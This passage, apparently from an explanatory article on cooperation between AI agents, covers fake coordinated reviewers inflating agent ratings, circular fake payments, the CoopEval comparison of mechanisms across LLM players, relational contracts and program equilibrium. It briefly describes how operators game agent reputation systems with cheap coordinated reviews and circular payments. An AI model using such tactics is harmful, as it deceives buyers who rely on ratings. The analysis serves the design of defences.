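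Xiong and colleagues traced which accounts had received their first funds from the same source, and on that basis flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as coordinated. Shared funding is indirect evidence, so some of those reviewers may be genuine. On Base, one of the three blockchains, removing the flagged reviewers' reviews left 87% of rated agents with no rating. A review there cost about a quarter of a cent, and a single top rating could lift the median agent's score above 90 out of 100.

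*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tying every agent to a verified principal, so that a reputation system can disregard praise from one principal's many agents. Where anyone must be able to register a name, *Anduin* (2026) proposes building reputations from completed payments instead of reviews. An operator can fake these payments too, by sending money in a circle between its own accounts, so the design aims to make such loops costly.

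*AgentValve* (2026) limits how much a buyer can lose. If honest agents are together willing to risk 50 on a group, adding a thousand fake members doesn't raise that limit.

### CoopEval: four mechanisms compared

*CoopEval*, by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, tested repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts on the same games. Two of the games were a prisoner's dilemma with t = s = 1 and the game with three agents and a common pool. In a third, the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5, and each can gain by slightly undercutting the other until both charge 2. In a fourth, the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over more money, while a partner who will multiply it decides whether to share the proceeds.

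The players were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. The researchers told each to maximise its own points and had them play in every combination, three times each. The mechanisms worked as follows:

- Under repetition, the same players met again with a probability of 0.8 and saw the last three rounds.
- Under reputation, players changed partners every round and saw each new partner's last three rounds. A fuller version also showed how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
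- A mediator is a third party that plays on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. The models proposed mediators and voted on them.
- Under contracts, the models proposed payments that depended on the players' actions, voted on the proposals, and then accepted or rejected the winner.

In the prisoner's dilemma, a good mediator cooperates on behalf of both players if both delegate to it, and defects on behalf of a player that delegates alone. Each player gets 2 if both delegate. A player that refuses while the other delegates gets at most 1, because the mediator defects against it. Delegating is therefore safe and requires no payments between the players.

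The paper proves that all four mechanisms can sustain cooperation among self-interested players. If an outcome is better for everyone than some equilibrium of the original game, it can result from a subgame-perfect equilibrium under a mediator or a contract. The same holds for repetition and the fuller form of reputation if further rounds are likely enough. In each case, players cooperate as long as everyone follows the plan, and otherwise return to that equilibrium of the original game. For records that go back only a few rounds, as in the experiments, the paper proves a weaker result, because players might not want to carry out the punishment they threaten.

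In practice the mechanisms differed greatly. On the scale below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 the payoff when everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Common pool | Traveller's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After better models spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
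| Reputation | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more. The paper has no such figure for reputation, where partners keep changing. Without a mechanism, switching makes things worse, because GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, loses users to models that exploit it. With a mechanism, the models that lose users are mostly those that use it badly. GPT-4o, for example, sometimes understood that delegating to the mediator was best but chose at random to "stay unpredictable". Once such models become rare, the others mostly meet partners that cooperate reliably, and cooperating earns them more than defecting.

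Reputation did poorly partly because the AI models responded oddly to the records. They cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record yet. In Friedman and Resnick's theoretical model, newcomers must do worse than established players, or everyone will keep changing names. The AI models instead favored newcomers over partners that had just cooperated, so an agent free to change its name might have gained by doing so even after behaving well. The models also cooperated less when they were shown more of the past.

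The experiment especially favored contracts. The program running each game recorded every action and transferred the points automatically, so every action could be verified and nobody could fail to pay. A contract for a security audit would have neither advantage. The experiment also favored repetition and reputation, because names were permanent and records were accurate, but a long-standing client and supplier may come close to those conditions. Repetition even did better than contracts in the trust game, which is the game most like paying a supplier in advance.

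The averages also don't show how the models divided the gains. Under contracts, Gemini without reasoning averaged 1.14, more than full cooperation would have given it, while GPT-4o averaged 0.45. Cooperation among the players also isn't always good for everyone else. In the traveller's dilemma, for example, the two sellers cooperate by keeping their prices high.

### How formal contracts affect informal ones

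A client and a supplier can combine a formal contract with a relational one. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) studies firms that do this with their employees. The welding equipment maker Lincoln Electric paid its workers by the piece. But in a typical year, half of a worker's pay was a bonus based on managers' judgement of qualities such as cooperation and dependability. A court can enforce the piece rate but not the bonus, so the workers have to trust the firm to pay it.

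A formal contract can destroy that trust by reducing what a party loses when the trust breaks down. Suppose a client promises an auditing agent a bonus of 12 for each thorough audit, and the relationship is worth 4 per round to the client. With a discount factor of d = 0.8, the client would lose 4 × 4 = 16 in future value by breaking its promise. This is more than the bonus, so it pays.

Now suppose a new automatic test lets the client buy simpler audits under a formal contract, worth 2 per round to it. If the client keeps the 12, it can fall back on these audits, so it loses only 4 × (4 - 2) = 8, less than the 12 it keeps. The supplier can foresee that the client won't pay, so it stops doing thorough work. Having the extra option therefore leaves the client with 2 per round instead of 4.

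The test can have the opposite effect if it also makes the existing relationship more valuable. If using it alongside the bonus raises the relationship's value to 6 per round, breaking the promise costs the client 4 × (6 - 2) = 16, so the client again pays the bonus. Baker and colleagues prove that both effects can occur, and that a formal measure close enough to perfect makes every informal bonus unworkable.

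Easy search for new partners can weaken relationships in the same way. A client that can find an equally good supplier in a directory within seconds loses little by cheating its current one, unless the new supplier can see that it cheated.

### Agents that can read each other's code

Two programs can cooperate in a single meeting, without a contract or a shared history, if each can read the other's code before acting. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes a solution that Moshe Tennenholtz published in 2004. Each player submits a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defects otherwise. In CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma, two such programs each receive a payoff of 2. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects and the player who switched gets at most 1, so neither gains by switching. Tennenholtz called this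 a program equilibrium.

Requiring an exact copy makes the arrangement fragile, since one extra space in the code ends cooperation. Researchers have since designed programs that cooperate when they can prove that the other program will cooperate, even if its code is different, and that never cooperate with a program that defects.

Each side must also be sure that the code it reads is the code that will run. Secure hardware might confirm this, but a principal may not want to reveal instructions that include the highest price it will pay. Reading a language model's weights doesn't reliably show what the model will do, and two copies of the same model can behave differently when given different instructions.

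A short program that controls the money would be easier to read than the negotiating model, but the supplier would still have to trust the sensor the program uses to check whether the tool fits.
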